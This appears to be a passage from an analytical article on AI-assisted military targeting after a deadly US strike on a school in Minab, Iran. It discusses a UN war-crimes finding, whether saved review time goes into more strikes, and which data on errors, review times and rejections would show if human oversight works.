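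In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). That is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. For the strike on the school, the mission named the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It had written to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which makes its findings against the United States harder to dismiss as partisan. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* covers both findings.

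The day before Lotz's article, witnesses at a hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, summarises their concern as one of speed. The Minab strike supports the concern about approval better than the concern about speed. People approved the strike and their approval didn't help, but an extra hour with the same record might not have helped either.

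Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could be a good use of AI, since software could compare every building on a target list with recent images, maps and websites and pass mismatches to an analyst. The software would have to search outside the target database to avoid simply confirming old entries faster than people can.

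### Where the saved time goes

Supporters say these tools give people more time to think. Asked about the Somalia analysis, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Critics say commanders use the saved time for more strikes. Both outcomes are possible with the same software. For example, a hypothetical targeting staff with 60 working hours a day might adopt a tool that cuts the time needed to collect information on a target from 50 minutes to 10. The staff could spend the 40 minutes saved on examining that target more carefully or on preparing more strikes.

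| | Targets a day | Collecting, per target | Checking, per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 60 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Saved time goes into checking | 60 | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Saved time goes into more targets | 180 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

In the last row, the staff checks each target as carefully as before. But if 5% of targets are still wrong after a ten-minute check, the staff approves nine wrong targets a day instead of three. If the longer checks in the middle row cut that share to 2%, it approves about one a day.

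The public evidence fits the last row of the table better than the middle one. Kochavi described Gospel's benefit as more targets. Alleged US strikes in Somalia more than doubled after Maven arrived. The officer who spoke to Bloomberg said Maven raised the pace from 30 targets an hour to 80, which means less time per target and is worse than any row in the table. According to an Airwars analysis cited by the Associated Press, US and Israeli forces hit more sites in the opening days of the Iran campaign than in the opening days of other recent campaigns by either country, including Gaza. No force has published an example of adopting such a tool, keeping the number of strikes steady and spending longer on each.

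That doesn't prove the tools caused the extra strikes. Governments wanted more intense campaigns in all these wars and might have ordered them anyway, with more staff or poorer checks. The looser rules in Somalia and Gaza would have raised the number of strikes even without any software. A fair test needs three kinds of data. Armed forces probably hold much of it already, because systems like Maven pass requests and approvals through software that can record them.

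- **Errors per strike.** This is the share of strikes that hit the wrong object or person, counted separately for targets that AI helped to find and for the rest. A total number of errors can't separate a worse process from a busier one.
- **Review times.** These run from the moment a person opens a nomination to the moment they decide. The shortest times matter more than the average, because a few long reviews can hide many that lasted four seconds.
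- **Rejected nominations.** The force would record how many targets each reviewer turned down, and why.

Each figure can mislead on its own. A fall in rejections probably means the tool has improved if review times hold steady and errors per strike also fall. But if review times fall too and errors don't, the reviewers are probably just approving what they see.

The best comparison would be between strikes with and without AI support in the same country, in the same months and under the same rules. That would remove the main weakness of the Somalia analysis. But to tell an error rate of 1 in 7 from 1 in 5 by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 700 strikes in each group. Airwars counted about a third of that number in Somalia over all four years, while the war in Iran passed it on the first day.

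Outsiders can't do this work, because the Pentagon keeps secret even the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven supported. Official denials are a poor substitute. After The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, Cooper said that 38 of the 39 cases, all except Minab, had no link to an American munition, according to a separate Airwars incident record (2026). He may be right, but he has not published the assessment behind the statement. The Pentagon has disclosed much more quickly before, accepting responsibility and explaining what had happened less than a month after an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021.
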